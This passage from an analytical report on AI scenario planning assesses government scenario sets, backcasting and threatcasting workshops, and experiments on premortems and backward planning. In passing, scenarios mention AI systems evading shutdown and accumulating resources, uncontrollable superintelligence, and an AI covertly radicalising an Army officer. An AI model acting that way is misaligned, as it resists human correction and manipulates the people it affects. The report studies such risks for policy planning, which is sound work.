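| Canada, 2025 | Five levels of capability, two of control, three numbers of developers | 30 | 5 |
| CFG, 2025 | Nine drivers with two states each | 512 | 5 |

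The five British scenarios of 2026 cover about 0.03 percent of the combinations, and CFG's five storylines cover about 1 percent, or somewhat more if their separate endings count. The five Canadian scenarios cover nine of the 30 combinations on a generous count, because some fit more than one combination. Rogue ASI allows for any number of developers, Hypercompetition for two or more, and Precarious Precipice for either a plateau or fast progress.

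These percentages aren't a fair measure of quality. Many combinations are nearly identical or make no sense, and a team can lower its percentage just by using a finer scale. Checking which pairs of outcomes never occur together is more informative, because a policy often depends on two drivers at once.

Suppose that 1 and 2 in the British table count as low, and 4 and 5 as high. The six drivers form 15 pairs, and each pair can be low–low, low–high, high–low or high–high, which makes 60 combinations. The five scenarios contain 34 of them. The 26 missing combinations include very capable AI with good security, and development by a few companies with strong international cooperation. An official who wants to know whether a treaty would still help if two companies dominated the market will find no scenario with both conditions.

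The Canadian set has a different gap. It omits all 12 combinations in which AI is uncontrollable but not superintelligent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left them out because less capable systems seem easier to control, although in Precarious Precipice they mention the risk of losing control of some AI agents. The gap matters because in Open Frontier some systems evade shutdown and accumulate resources even though AI is far from superintelligent.

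In principle, six scenarios are enough to close such gaps, covering every combination of high and low for any two of up to ten drivers. All the drivers are low in one scenario, and each driver is high in a different set of three of the other five. Any two sets of three out of five overlap, so any two drivers are both high in at least one scenario. Because the sets differ, each driver is also high at least once while the other is low. The limit is ten drivers because there are ten ways to choose three scenarios out of five.

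Some of those six scenarios would be absurd, such as one in which nobody uses AI but it still takes most people's jobs. Planners therefore shouldn't adopt the design mechanically. But they can list the pairs missing from their own set and explain why each was left out. This takes an afternoon and would have exposed the gaps in both government sets.

### Where the edge of the plausible lies

The scenario sets differ in the slowest AI progress they consider. The British team excluded a future in which AI barely improves by 2030. The Canadian set includes one, but only as a thought experiment. In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI improves for several years before large training runs stop being worthwhile.

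At the upper edge, the Government Office for Science describes AI that outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks. The office warns in its key findings that AI could threaten humanity's existence if governments don't intervene, but the Take-Off scenario includes that possibility only in its outlook to 2040. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a much more capable AI system, which within a few years has more mental capacity than all of humanity combined. An actor that controls such a system could overpower any actor without one.

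The scenarios' dates matter as much as their capability levels. On the slow British trajectory, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR's figure for November 2026 is 27 hours, already more than three working days. On the middle trajectory, AI in 2030 handles tasks in fields such as software that take a month (about 167 working hours) or longer. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI will reach 167 hours around September 2027, and if they double every 7 months, around the middle of 2028.

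The office describes AI that rarely makes mistakes, which is a higher standard than METR's 50 percent success rate. The slow scenarios also concern adoption, jobs and international relations, so the comparison does not show that they are obsolete. But it suggests that officials should prepare for the middle level of capability well before 2030. The Department of Health and Social Care went further and used only the three scenarios with advanced AI when it adapted the office's work.

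### Advice that holds in every scenario

The Government Office for Science leaves users to identify actions that work in every scenario. It recommends three exercises: working back from a preferred future, testing a policy against all five scenarios, and asking what an unexpected shock would do. Like Taylor, it keeps shocks separate from the main scenarios.

The office lists findings that it says recur in most or all of the scenarios. AI becomes more capable and changes routine mental work in all five. The office also expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, but in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at that level. A competition authority that relied on this finding would be unprepared for that scenario.

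Economic growth isn't a safe assumption either. AI raises growth in four of the scenarios and reduces it in Transformation Economy, where unemployment cuts consumer spending and much of the profit goes abroad. A finance ministry that plans to fund retraining from AI-driven growth would lack the money in that scenario, even though far more people would need retraining.

Help for displaced workers passes the test better, since some workers lose their jobs to AI in every British scenario. The number varies enormously, so a useful scheme must be able to expand quickly. Protection against cyberattacks is also worthwhile in all five British scenarios. The Canadian recommendations include it for AI Stall and Precarious Precipice, but ordinary defences would probably achieve little against a hostile superintelligence. Whether a measure holds in every scenario therefore depends on how extreme a scenario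 the planners include.

Advice can also apply in every scenario because it is vague. For example, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend international cooperation in all five of their scenarios, but for a different purpose in each.

| Scenario | Purpose of cooperation |
|---|---|
| AI Stall | Rules on autonomous weapons |
| Precarious Precipice | Limits on dangerous systems and, if necessary, on adoption |
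| Hypercompetition | Preventing war between the owners of superintelligence |
| Hyperpower | Stopping one faction from using superintelligence to rule everyone else |
| Rogue ASI | Preventing anyone from building an uncontrollable system |

A diplomat can't negotiate all of this in one treaty. The common element is probably something more modest, such as regular contact between governments and agreed ways to inspect AI developers. The diplomat could begin with those and leave the rest until it is clearer which agreement the world needs.

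The advice on adoption depends on the scenario. For AI Stall, the recommendation is to encourage widespread adoption. For Precarious Precipice, it is that governments promote reliable systems but also consider limiting how far people hand decisions over to AI. An official could encourage adoption now while making sure that important services can still run without AI if limits become necessary.

### What the field's methods lack

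Scenario writers take many of their assumptions from forecasts, so weaknesses in forecasting affect their scenarios. Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power and trend extrapolations. Their review is limited because they did not search the literature systematically and because language models drafted most of the text. The researchers checked every citation and found that the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist.

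The most basic problem is that nobody can score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived under the definitions forecasters use. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions. Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions might not do as well on events without precedent.

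The target is also unclear. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the median answer for the full automation of labour was 2116. Participants in RAND exercises in 2024 gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. The British team avoided some of this confusion by describing what AI can do in each scenario instead of relying on the term AGI.

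Benchmarks of AI progress quickly become outdated. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years, but scores rose from about 43 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86 percent for GPT-4 in 2023, close to the level of human experts. Many models have since scored within a few points of one another, so the test can no longer distinguish them. Some scores are also inflated because the models' training data included the test questions. A planner who chooses a benchmark as an indicator should expect to replace it before the scenario's end date.

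Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals usually build the most influential models of AI timelines, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or check the code for errors. The scenario sets have a similar problem, although CFG published the definitions and some of the rules that another team would need to repeat its work.

Forecasts are also poorly connected to decisions. Telling an official that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't show whether a new law would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the chance changes under different policies. For the British scenarios, a forecaster could estimate the chance of a major outage caused by an AI system in 2029, first with compulsory security tests for downloadable models and then without them. The difference between the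 two estimates would help an official decide whether the tests are worth their cost.

Sarma and colleagues also want planners to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. One trigger they suggest is an AI system that can complete on its own software projects lasting several weeks. Under the two assumptions about METR's time horizon, that horizon would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, between May and October 2027. An agency whose plans depend on slow progress would therefore need its alternative plan ready within months.

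## AI pathways built backward from an outcome

The Government Office for Science left it to officials to work back from a preferred future. Other groups have published backcasting exercises for AI. Most started from a good outcome in 2035 or 2045, but researchers working with the US Army started from threats. A backcast is most useful to a planner if it separates necessary steps from details specific to one story, specifies who should act and when, and shows which early actions suit more than one end state.

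### Two hopeful worlds and three historical cases

RAND and the Long Run Institute held a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pilot for combining backcasting with historical cases. The institute's staff supplied the history. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with the organisers.

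The participants split into two groups, and each group received a different world set in 2045.

- *Rising Choir* is highly decentralised. An open-source AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people, who use it to decide everything from local drinking fountains to treaties. Humanoid robots do more than 95 percent of daily tasks, and the world economy has grown twentyfold.
- *The Singularis* is less decentralised. People with AI enhancements live in harmony with people who have none. AI systems manage the allocation of resources, and people work ten hours a week.

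Both worlds have a universal basic income. Rising Choir came from a competition run by Existential Hope, a programme of the US non-profit Foresight Institute. RAND staff wrote The Singularis to balance it.

Each group imagined it had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI had unexpectedly produced a good world. The group had to explain what people did between 2025 and 2030, how later events followed, and which surprises helped or got in the way. A journalist then interviewed each group's spokesperson as if they were the author.

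The historians presented three cases. One covered job losses and stagnant wages during industrialisation, another covered the slow spread of technologies such as electricity and the investment bubbles that came with them, and the last covered American monopolies in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The groups then revised their pathways.

In the Singularis group's route to its world, patients with chronic diseases demand AI enhancements as treatment, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually come to give people abilities beyond normal health. Armies or wealthy customers could instead be the first buyers, but one workable route is enough for a hopeful outcome. The group left open who would get the enhancements and who would decide. The end state depends on both, because enhanced and unenhanced people are unlikely to live in harmony if most of them think the distribution is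 unfair.

The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning questioning whether its world was believable. For the economy to grow twentyfold between 2025 and 2045, it would have to grow by about 16 percent a year. Participants pointed out that new technology has not always raised productivity, and they expected populations to fall in China, Western Europe and South Korea. They concluded that either robots and higher productivity would have to make up for the missing workers, or economic power would have to shift to younger regions such as Africa and Latin America. This conclusion is the closest the workshop came to a necessary condition, because it follows from the end state rather than from one story about how people got there.

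The organisers had asked about 2025 to 2030, but Lempert and colleagues report no dated events from either group. In the final discussion, participants wanted competition law that could deal with AI monopolies, more flexible regulation, and cooperation among many countries. They did not say which agency should act or by when.

The organisers hoped to find near-term policies compatible with many good futures, but a policy can easily be compatible with a future without being necessary to it. Stronger competition law is compatible with both worlds, yet only Rising Choir clearly requires it, because power there is decentralised by definition. The Singularis could perhaps function with one large AI provider under strict public control.

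### Did the history help?

Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped. In the morning, the groups mostly criticised the scenarios and sketched familiar pathways. In the afternoon, they discussed larger changes, such as how people might replace institutions designed in the 20th century. The organisers acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the exercise, so they can't show that the historical cases caused the difference.

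Other explanations are plausible. By the afternoon, the participants had already spent a session on the task and heard the other group's ideas. Everyone had also received a 30-page text on the historical cases before the workshop, which makes the morning and afternoon harder to compare.

The historical cases may even have narrowed the discussion. In the final session, participants focused on monopolies, boom-and-bust investment and displaced workers, the subjects of the three cases. They had already raised monopolies and disappointing productivity in the morning, but they might have got those ideas from the advance reading.

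For future workshops, Lempert and colleagues suggest surveys before and after, analysis of what participants say, and a comparison of workshops with and without the historical cases. Only the comparison could separate the effect of the cases from the effect of having a second session. They would also like more detailed scenarios, a wider range of people, and for participants to write their own scenarios, which might take a second day.

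Their account probably also includes thinking from after the workshop. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that useful AI may need less capital than people assumed, but DeepSeek became widely known in the United States only in January 2025, seven months after the workshop.

### A European goal in two imposed futures

CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, ran a two-day exercise on how Europe could build an "ecosystem of excellence" in AI by 2045. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller et al., 2025) reports the results. Fifteen of the 21 experts who took part came from outside CEPS, including people from the OECD, LinkedIn, KPMG and the Centre for Future Generations.

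The funder appears to be Google's charitable arm, since CEPS lists the Google Foundation on its page for the project, *European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*. In *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*, Google named CEPS among the first recipients of a €5 million fund for research and debate on AI policy. One of the exercise's drivers was whether companies or governments direct AI research, and Google has an interest in that question. The results don't obviously favour the company, since participants worried about concentrated ownership of AI and discussed windfall taxes on AI profits.

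The exercise used four drivers with two states each, which allow 16 combinations. On the first day, the experts voted on which states were likely to occur together. They linked company-led research with exponential progress and job automation, and government-led research with slower progress and AI that assists workers. The organisers then added the last driver, global governance, using the less obvious pairing to avoid a pure utopia and a pure dystopia.

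In the fast future, countries coordinate their rules, companies lead research, AI improves exponentially and machines replace many workers. The slow future reverses all four. Because the drivers all change together, nobody can tell which one makes a policy necessary, which is an extreme form of the problem in Taylor's table. A minority of the experts thought that governments could also achieve exponential progress if they pooled their resources. Neither group worked on that combination, though it would interest anyone planning large public investments in AI.

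On the second day, one group worked back from each future. In Robinson's terms, the ecosystem of excellence was the goal, and the two futures supplied the exogenous variables. Aires Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that participants found this difficult. The goal also had no numerical target, so people in 2045 could reasonably disagree about whether Europe had reached it.

The group with the fast future struggled to make sense of that future's economy. If AI makes production almost free and a few people own the AI, it isn't clear who would invest or how the system would stay stable. Participants also disagreed about whether governments could redistribute income before mass unemployment arrived. Some cited the New Deal, the US economic reforms of the 1930s, as evidence that governments could act quickly.

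New Deal programs took very different amounts of time to start. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young unemployed men work on public land, enrolled its first member about five weeks after President Roosevelt took office. Monthly Social Security pensions began in 1940, more than four years after Congress passed the law. A planner therefore needs to estimate separately how long each measure will take, as with the trigger levels for AI audits.

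The group sorted its ideas by difficulty instead.

- *Relatively easy, short term*: tax incentives for companies to retrain workers, and standards for the quality of data
- *Harder, short term*: worker representation across professions, and measures of performance that include well-being
- *Hard, long term*: redistribution of productivity gains, shorter working hours, and new forms of active citizenship

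This order helps an official find something to do this year, but someone who reads the list as a timetable might leave redistribution until last, when it should probably come first. If a hard measure takes ten years and an easy one takes two, the hard one has to start eight years earlier for both to be ready on the same date.

The two groups' proposals overlap in part.

| Policy area | Fast future | Slow future |
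|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Partnerships between government and companies | Centrally governed capacity for public research and small companies |
| Training | Tax incentives for companies that train workers | AI in school curricula and professional training |
| Sharing the gains | Basic income and taxes on AI profits or robots, without agreement on the details | Higher taxes on firms whose productivity gains most from AI |
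| Worker representation | Representation across professions | None reported |
| Public procurement | None reported | Government contracts that support many small AI companies |

Aires Gomes and colleagues conclude that success in both futures depends on procurement, worker participation and evidence-based adaptation. Their account of the backcasts does not fully support this, because they mention procurement only in the slow future and worker representation only in the fast one.

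Both groups proposed measures on computing power, training and sharing the gains, but the moderators had asked about all three, so the overlap shows only that both could find something to propose. The case for starting early is strongest for training, because the experts expected demand for labour to fall even with slow progress. The training would still have to differ, since workers in the slow future would learn to use AI in their jobs, while many in the fast future would need different jobs.

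### Timelines to 2045 and 2035

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, held a worldbuilding contest that did require dates. Entrants described a good world in 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years, along with a year-by-year timeline from the present and short stories about daily life there.

A yearly timeline makes entrants think about order and speed. If AGI arrives in 2040 and a treaty to control it takes six years to negotiate, talks have to begin by 2034. But a contest of this kind rewards a convincing story, and entrants did not have to show that any particular event was necessary. The rules also excluded major wars and other global catastrophes, so entrants did not have to explain how countries had kept the peace.

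The entries could still help an analyst look for necessary conditions, because many people wrote different routes to similar end states. A step that appears in every believable route would be a candidate. The institute has continued to promote this kind of work. *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists a 2025 course that taught worldbuilding and backcasting for scenarios set in 2035.

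The Foresight Institute published two longer pathways in 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them using interviews and feedback from 26 people, 13 for each pathway. In *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the institute describes both as plausible futures for 2035, not predictions or endorsements.

- *Tool AI* is a future of powerful AI systems with limited agency, which help people but don't act autonomously. It explores whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits that people expect from AGI.
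- *d/acc* stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Many groups develop technology from the bottom up, with an emphasis on technologies that protect people.

The Tool AI future by definition requires developers to limit how far AI acts on its own. Laws, treaties or customers' preferences could each bring this about, so none of them is necessary by itself. The requirement has become harder to meet because public models already complete long tasks on their own. Reaching this future would probably involve restricting systems that people already use.

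Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's announcement was surprised, because only one of 39 people in his survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had supported banning AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave time to prepare for AGI. If so, the 2035 outcome is an intermediate stage, and the planner also has to explain how people would move on from it safely.

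The same commenter questioned parts of the d/acc pathway, which includes local solar and battery systems that keep working when the main grid fails. He objected that batteries are far too expensive for several days of storage, and suggested large-scale compressed air or pumped hydropower instead. His objection weakens one step, but the pathway remains possible because communities can store backup power in other ways.

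The Foresight Institute also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to publish questions about key milestones in each pathway. These resemble the question clusters that Scoblic and Tetlock recommend, but the $5,000 in prizes went to the best comments, so people had no financial reason to forecast accurately. A forecasting question also doesn't make anyone responsible for achieving the milestone.

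Erkers discussed combining the pathways in a podcast interview, *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). Some early actions would suit both, such as developing AI tools that find security flaws for a person to fix. Others conflict, because limits on autonomous AI become harder to enforce as more small groups develop their own systems. A government that wants to keep both futures open could first fund tools that suit both, but it would eventually have to decide how much control over developers it needs.

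### Threatcasting

Threatcasting applies backcasting to feared futures. Vanatta and Johnson chose a ten-year horizon because it lies beyond most political terms and current projects, so participants have less reason to defend their present work. They divide the method into four phases.

1. *Research synthesis.* Experts give short talks. Groups of three or four people list the important points, decide whether each is good or bad, and suggest responses.
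2. *Futurecasting.* Each group rolls dice to select points from the talks, then writes a story about one person who experiences a threat. It retells the event from the adversary's side, including the obstacles, technology and training involved.
3. *Backcasting.* The group works back to the present and looks for ways to disrupt the threat, reduce the harm or recover from it.
4. *Synthesis.* The organisers compare all the stories, look for patterns and write a report with recommendations.

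In the backcasting phase, participants place "gates" and "flags" along the timeline. A gate is an action defenders control, such as installing backup power. A flag is an event they can't control but should watch for, such as a scientific breakthrough. Flags should have lasting effects that make the feared future more likely. In this report's terms, a gate can become a milestone in a plan to prevent the threat, and a flag is a kind of indicator.

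Whether an event is a gate or a flag depends on who the defender is. A legislature can regulate the companies that develop AI, but an army can only watch them. The Army Cyber Institute's *A Widening Attack Plain* (2017) dealt with this by sorting gates into those the Army could carry out directly, those that needed collaboration, and those it could only influence. It looked ahead to 2026 and set milestones for the next four and eight years. According to the institute's announcement, the study came from an August 2016 workshop with 25 participants.

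### The 2017 study of AI

The workshop behind Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues' *The New Dogs of War* (2017) concentrated on AI. The Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2019) reports that participants produced 22 futures. They drew on 90 points that they had extracted from six sets of expert views. Taking one point from each set allows about 9.4 million combinations. Groups roll dice to select their points, which prevents them from choosing only those that fit their favourite future, although the selected points may not fit together well.

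One group wrote the story of the billionaire whose AI team moves to the Middle East. The team builds AI to manage a city's electricity, and the host nation uses it to direct a robot army against a neighbour's power grid. The host's main obstacle is its lack of expertise in AI and robotics, so it recruits the Americans. It also needs a manufacturer that will build the robots without raising suspicion.

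Vanatta and Johnson report three gates from this group.

- Governments, with help from universities and companies, learn which AI research others could turn into weapons, and researchers learn about the global implications of their work and how to protect themselves.
- Countries secure their infrastructure and install backups for critical systems.
- AI research becomes an open, shared human project that no single country or company controls.

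The last gate could make this threat worse. If anyone can study and copy the best AI, the host nation has less need to lure a foreign team. The last gate could also clash with the first, because a government that finds research with military uses may want to keep it secret. Supporters of openness could reply that it would let other countries see the host's capabilities and prepare defences. The group would have had to compare these effects before recommending both gates.

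Backups for the power grid are a better choice because they help however the attacker obtained its AI. They are not a complete answer, since the host nation also invades a second neighbour. Intervening at the manufacturer is also possible, but the host could buy robots abroad or build its own factory. Keeping the billionaire at home would not prevent the war, because the host could have hired a different team. The group told a specific story, and only some of its gates would work against other versions.

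The group's flags are too broad to give much warning. One was that market forces and social demand encourage AI development, which was already true in 2017. Another was that private companies gain technological powers equal to those of states, which could happen in many ways unrelated to a robot army. A more useful flag would be a small state buying many industrial robots soon after recruiting a foreign AI team. The published example also gives no dates for the gates or flags, so users can't check later whether flags appeared on time and whether actions worked, as Vanatta and Johnson want them to.

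The synthesis phase partly guards against relying on one story. Four researchers analysed the results separately for 30 days, to keep a dominant personality from influencing everyone, and then met to agree on common themes. More than ten of the stories involved AI used for surveillance and coercion. An action that would help in most of those stories deserves more attention than one that fits only the billionaire's story. However, all the groups heard the same experts, so the number of stories on a theme is weak evidence of how likely it is.

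The researchers turned this theme into a four-page graphic novella, *Engineering a Traitor*, because senior leaders often don't read technical reports. In the story, AI targets an Army captain and gradually radicalises him without his knowledge. The novella may get a general's attention, but it also carries the risk that Montgomery and Nelson associate with vivid stories.

### An early action that recurs

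Building technical expertise in government is an early step in several of these exercises, even though their end states differ. Participants in the RAND workshop complained that officials have few sources of advanced advice on AI outside the large technology companies. In the slow CEPS future, governments need staff who can buy AI systems well and evaluate the results. The group that imagined the robot army wanted governments to understand which AI research has military uses.

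Agreement between these groups is better evidence than agreement within one workshop, because they worked separately and considered very different outcomes. But many of the participants work on public policy, and they might have recommended more expertise in government without imagining any future. An organiser could test this by asking a similar group what governments should do about AI, without giving it an end state. If that group gave the same answer, backcasting would have added little to the recommendation.

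Backcasting could still help turn the recommendation into a plan. For example, a science minister might be responsible for ensuring that, by June 2028, 40 civil servants can test an advanced AI model without the developer's help. If training takes a year and recruitment takes six months, recruitment has to start by the end of 2026.

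## Experiments on scenario thinking and backward reasoning

Lempert and colleagues couldn't tell how much their workshop had improved on what the same people would have said without it. A controlled experiment can answer that kind of question, because researchers assign people at random to different methods and compare the results. Most of the relevant experiments test one ingredient of the cone or of backcasting, often by giving students a small task, which is very different from having officials spend a day or two on AI policy.

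### Explaining an event as if it had happened

Backcasting relies on prospective hindsight, explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Supporters often say that this makes people 30 percent better at finding the causes of future events, a figure that goes back to *Back to the Future: Temporal Perspective in the Explanation of Events*, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in 2007, writing that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". STVP, an entrepreneurship centre at Stanford University, repeats the claim in the same words.

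In an experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than participants who considered that it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. The additional reasons could be insights, repetitions or mistakes, so the experiment does not support Klein's use of the word "correctly".

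A longer list is still useful to someone who can check it. A police analyst looking for ways into a port's computer network would rather reject three bad ideas than miss a good one. But listing reasons for a briefly described event is a much smaller task than tracing twenty years of AI policy, and having more reasons doesn't necessarily make a pathway better.

Backcasting asks participants to treat an outcome as certain and to look back on it. Mitchell and colleagues also tested these two elements separately, and found that certainty produced the extra reasons while looking back made no difference by itself. If the same is true of policy questions, an organiser could tell participants that the outcome will happen without asking them to look back on it. Imagining a bestseller from 2045, as RAND's participants did, may make the exercise more enjoyable without producing more reasons.

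People tend to judge an imaginary event more likely after explaining how it could happen. Someone who spends a day working back from an AI catastrophe may therefore raise their estimate of its probability without any new evidence. Organisers can check for this by asking participants to estimate the probability before and after the exercise.

### Premortems

In a premortem, a project leader tells the team that its plan has failed, and the members write down why. This resembles a backcast from a feared outcome, but the team starts with a plan and doesn't have to produce a dated pathway.

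Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, compared five conditions in which 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu virus. According to Collins, the premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

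Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident. If a plan has a 60 percent chance of success, a premortem that lowers someone's estimate from 80 to 60 percent corrects an error, while one that lowers it from 60 to 40 percent creates an error of the same size. The students judged a hypothetical plan, so nobody could check whether their estimates became more accurate. The task was closer to public policy than most tasks in this field, but the participants were not officials and had no responsibility for the plan.

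In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) tested whether imagining success would have the same effect. They gave 53 students a plan for changing their email passwords after a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed, others that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most after imagined failure, with an effect size of 0.81 standard deviations. Imagined success had no clear effect compared with the control group.

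RAND, CEPS and the Future of Life Institute all asked people to work back from good futures, but this may do little to expose overconfidence. An organiser could add a second session in which participants assume their pathway has failed and explain why.

In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in a group. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because an experiment with about 21 people in each condition can reliably detect only an effect of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more.

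*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a much larger set of studies, with 2,345 people who were predicting basketball or fantasy football results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Participants who imagined a bad result became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined a good one. But they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results.

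The participants were individuals with personal goals, so the result may not carry over to an institution. If it does, an AI company working back from a disaster might blame its competitors or the government and overlook its own decisions. In threatcasting terms, its timeline would have many flags and few gates. The facilitator could require that at least half the causes be things the company controls.

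*Insightful or Wishful* (2010) compared 481 American lawyers' predictions about their own cases with the results. Each lawyer set a minimum goal for a case and estimated the chance of reaching it. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and experienced lawyers were no better calibrated than newer ones. Some lawyers had to give reasons why they might miss the goal, but their estimates were no more accurate than the others'.

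This is stronger evidence about accuracy than the student experiments, because the participants were professionals and the cases were real. However, the lawyers considered why they *might* fail, while a premortem tells people that they *have* failed. If that certainty is what helps people find reasons, the lawyers' exercise left out the part of a premortem that works.

The experiment most like a technology workshop is in Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2016), which Collins describes in detail. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. A panel then scored the risks without knowing which method each team had used.

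The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying serious risks that planners had missed in the real project behind the exercise. Counting such risks comes closer to measuring foresight than recording a change in confidence does. But there were only about 17 to 25 teams, and a torpedo project has a known design and a clear customer, while a government working on AI may not agree on what counts as failure.

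Teams that identify a risk may not act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, observed ten teams with 68 members near the start of a year-long project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their games. A policy group may also fail to act on a risk if the obvious response is to give up something it wants.

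### Planning backward from a deadline

People often underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) tested whether planning in reverse order would reduce this bias. They trace the technique partly to Lovins and Robinson and report that nobody had tested its claimed benefits before.

In the first of four experiments, 232 psychology students imagined preparing for a dinner date at 8 p.m., starting from 2 p.m. They filled in a timeline of half-hour slots. One group worked backward from the date, another worked forward, and a third received no instructions about direction. Each student then predicted when they would start preparing and when they would be ready.

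Among the 179 women in the sample, the backward planners expected to be ready 32 minutes before the date, the forward planners 40 minutes before, and the third group 44 minutes before. The difference between the backward planners and the others was about a third of a standard deviation.

These backward planners expected to finish later, but they also expected to start later, 162 minutes before the date, compared with 192 and 198 in the other two groups. On average, they left about 130 minutes between starting and finishing, while the others left just over 150, so their later finishing time does not show that they allowed more time for delays. This pattern would be worrying in a government preparing for advanced AI, because the starting date determines whether it has enough time. A planner should therefore base the length of each step on evidence from similar projects, and not rely on working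 backward to produce a realistic estimate.

In all four experiments, Wiese and colleagues found that backward planners predicted they would finish later. In the fourth, participants reported when they had finished a real task, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased. The researchers think that planning in an unfamiliar order may disrupt people's idealised story of how the work will go, which makes them notice possible interruptions and competing demands. That explanation could apply to institutions too, but nobody has yet built a working system for governing very capable AI, so planners know fewer of the steps than a student does for an everyday task.

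Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, compared how people pursue goals after planning forward or backward. According to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*, the five studies involved about 300 university students. Compared with forward planners, backward planners were more motivated, felt less time pressure, expected more strongly to reach their goals and performed better. Park and colleagues attribute this to backward planners seeing the necessary tasks more clearly, especially when a goal is complex.

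The two teams' explanations conflict. Wiese and colleagues suggest that backward planning draws attention to obstacles. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?*, a summary of Park and colleagues' work, suggests that starting from the goal leads people to assume success, while planning forward makes them think about what could go wrong. The measured results are compatible, because a student can expect to finish an essay later than planned and still feel surer of meeting the deadline. But an organiser who wants participants to look for obstacles can't assume that working backward will lead them to do so.

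In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, Ünlü (2024) asked participants to plan an event one month or six months away. Backward planners again felt less time pressure and felt more likely to succeed, particularly when the event was six months away. But they did not find their plans any clearer, and they found the task harder than forward planners did. This casts some doubt on the idea that backward planning works by making the steps clearer.

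Greater motivation is welcome when planners will do the work themselves; for example, a student who feels confident may study harder. But participants in a workshop on Europe's future in 2045 have little control over most of the pathway, so greater confidence could just make them less critical of it.

### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

Montgomery and Nelson's warning about vivid stories is based on the conjunction fallacy, a well-established reasoning error in which someone judges two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

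Suppose an analyst considers two statements about the next five years.

- *Plain*: a major government halts the training of new AI models.
- *Detailed*: an AI-run cyberattack shuts down hospitals, and a major government halts the training of new AI models.

Suppose such an attack has a 20 percent chance, and a halt has a 30 percent chance after an attack and a 5 percent chance otherwise. The chance of the detailed story is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. The chance of a halt without an attack is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4 percent. The plain statement is true in both cases, so its chance is 10 percent.

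The detailed story can still feel more likely because the attack gives the government a reason to act. Readers may be responding to the 30 percent chance that the government would act after an attack, and forgetting that the attack itself probably won't happen.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this error among professional forecasters. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

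The participants were similar to the people who attend policy workshops, although they answered a single question without discussing it. No participant saw both statements, so none contradicted themselves directly. This makes the comparison realistic, because officials usually read a finished scenario without the plain version beside it.

Readers can also learn from a story's details. An analyst who had never considered a cyberattack might have given a halt only a 4 percent chance. After reading the story, the analyst would have good reason to raise that estimate to 10 percent, provided that the new figure applies to a halt from any cause and the analyst gives the story itself a lower probability.

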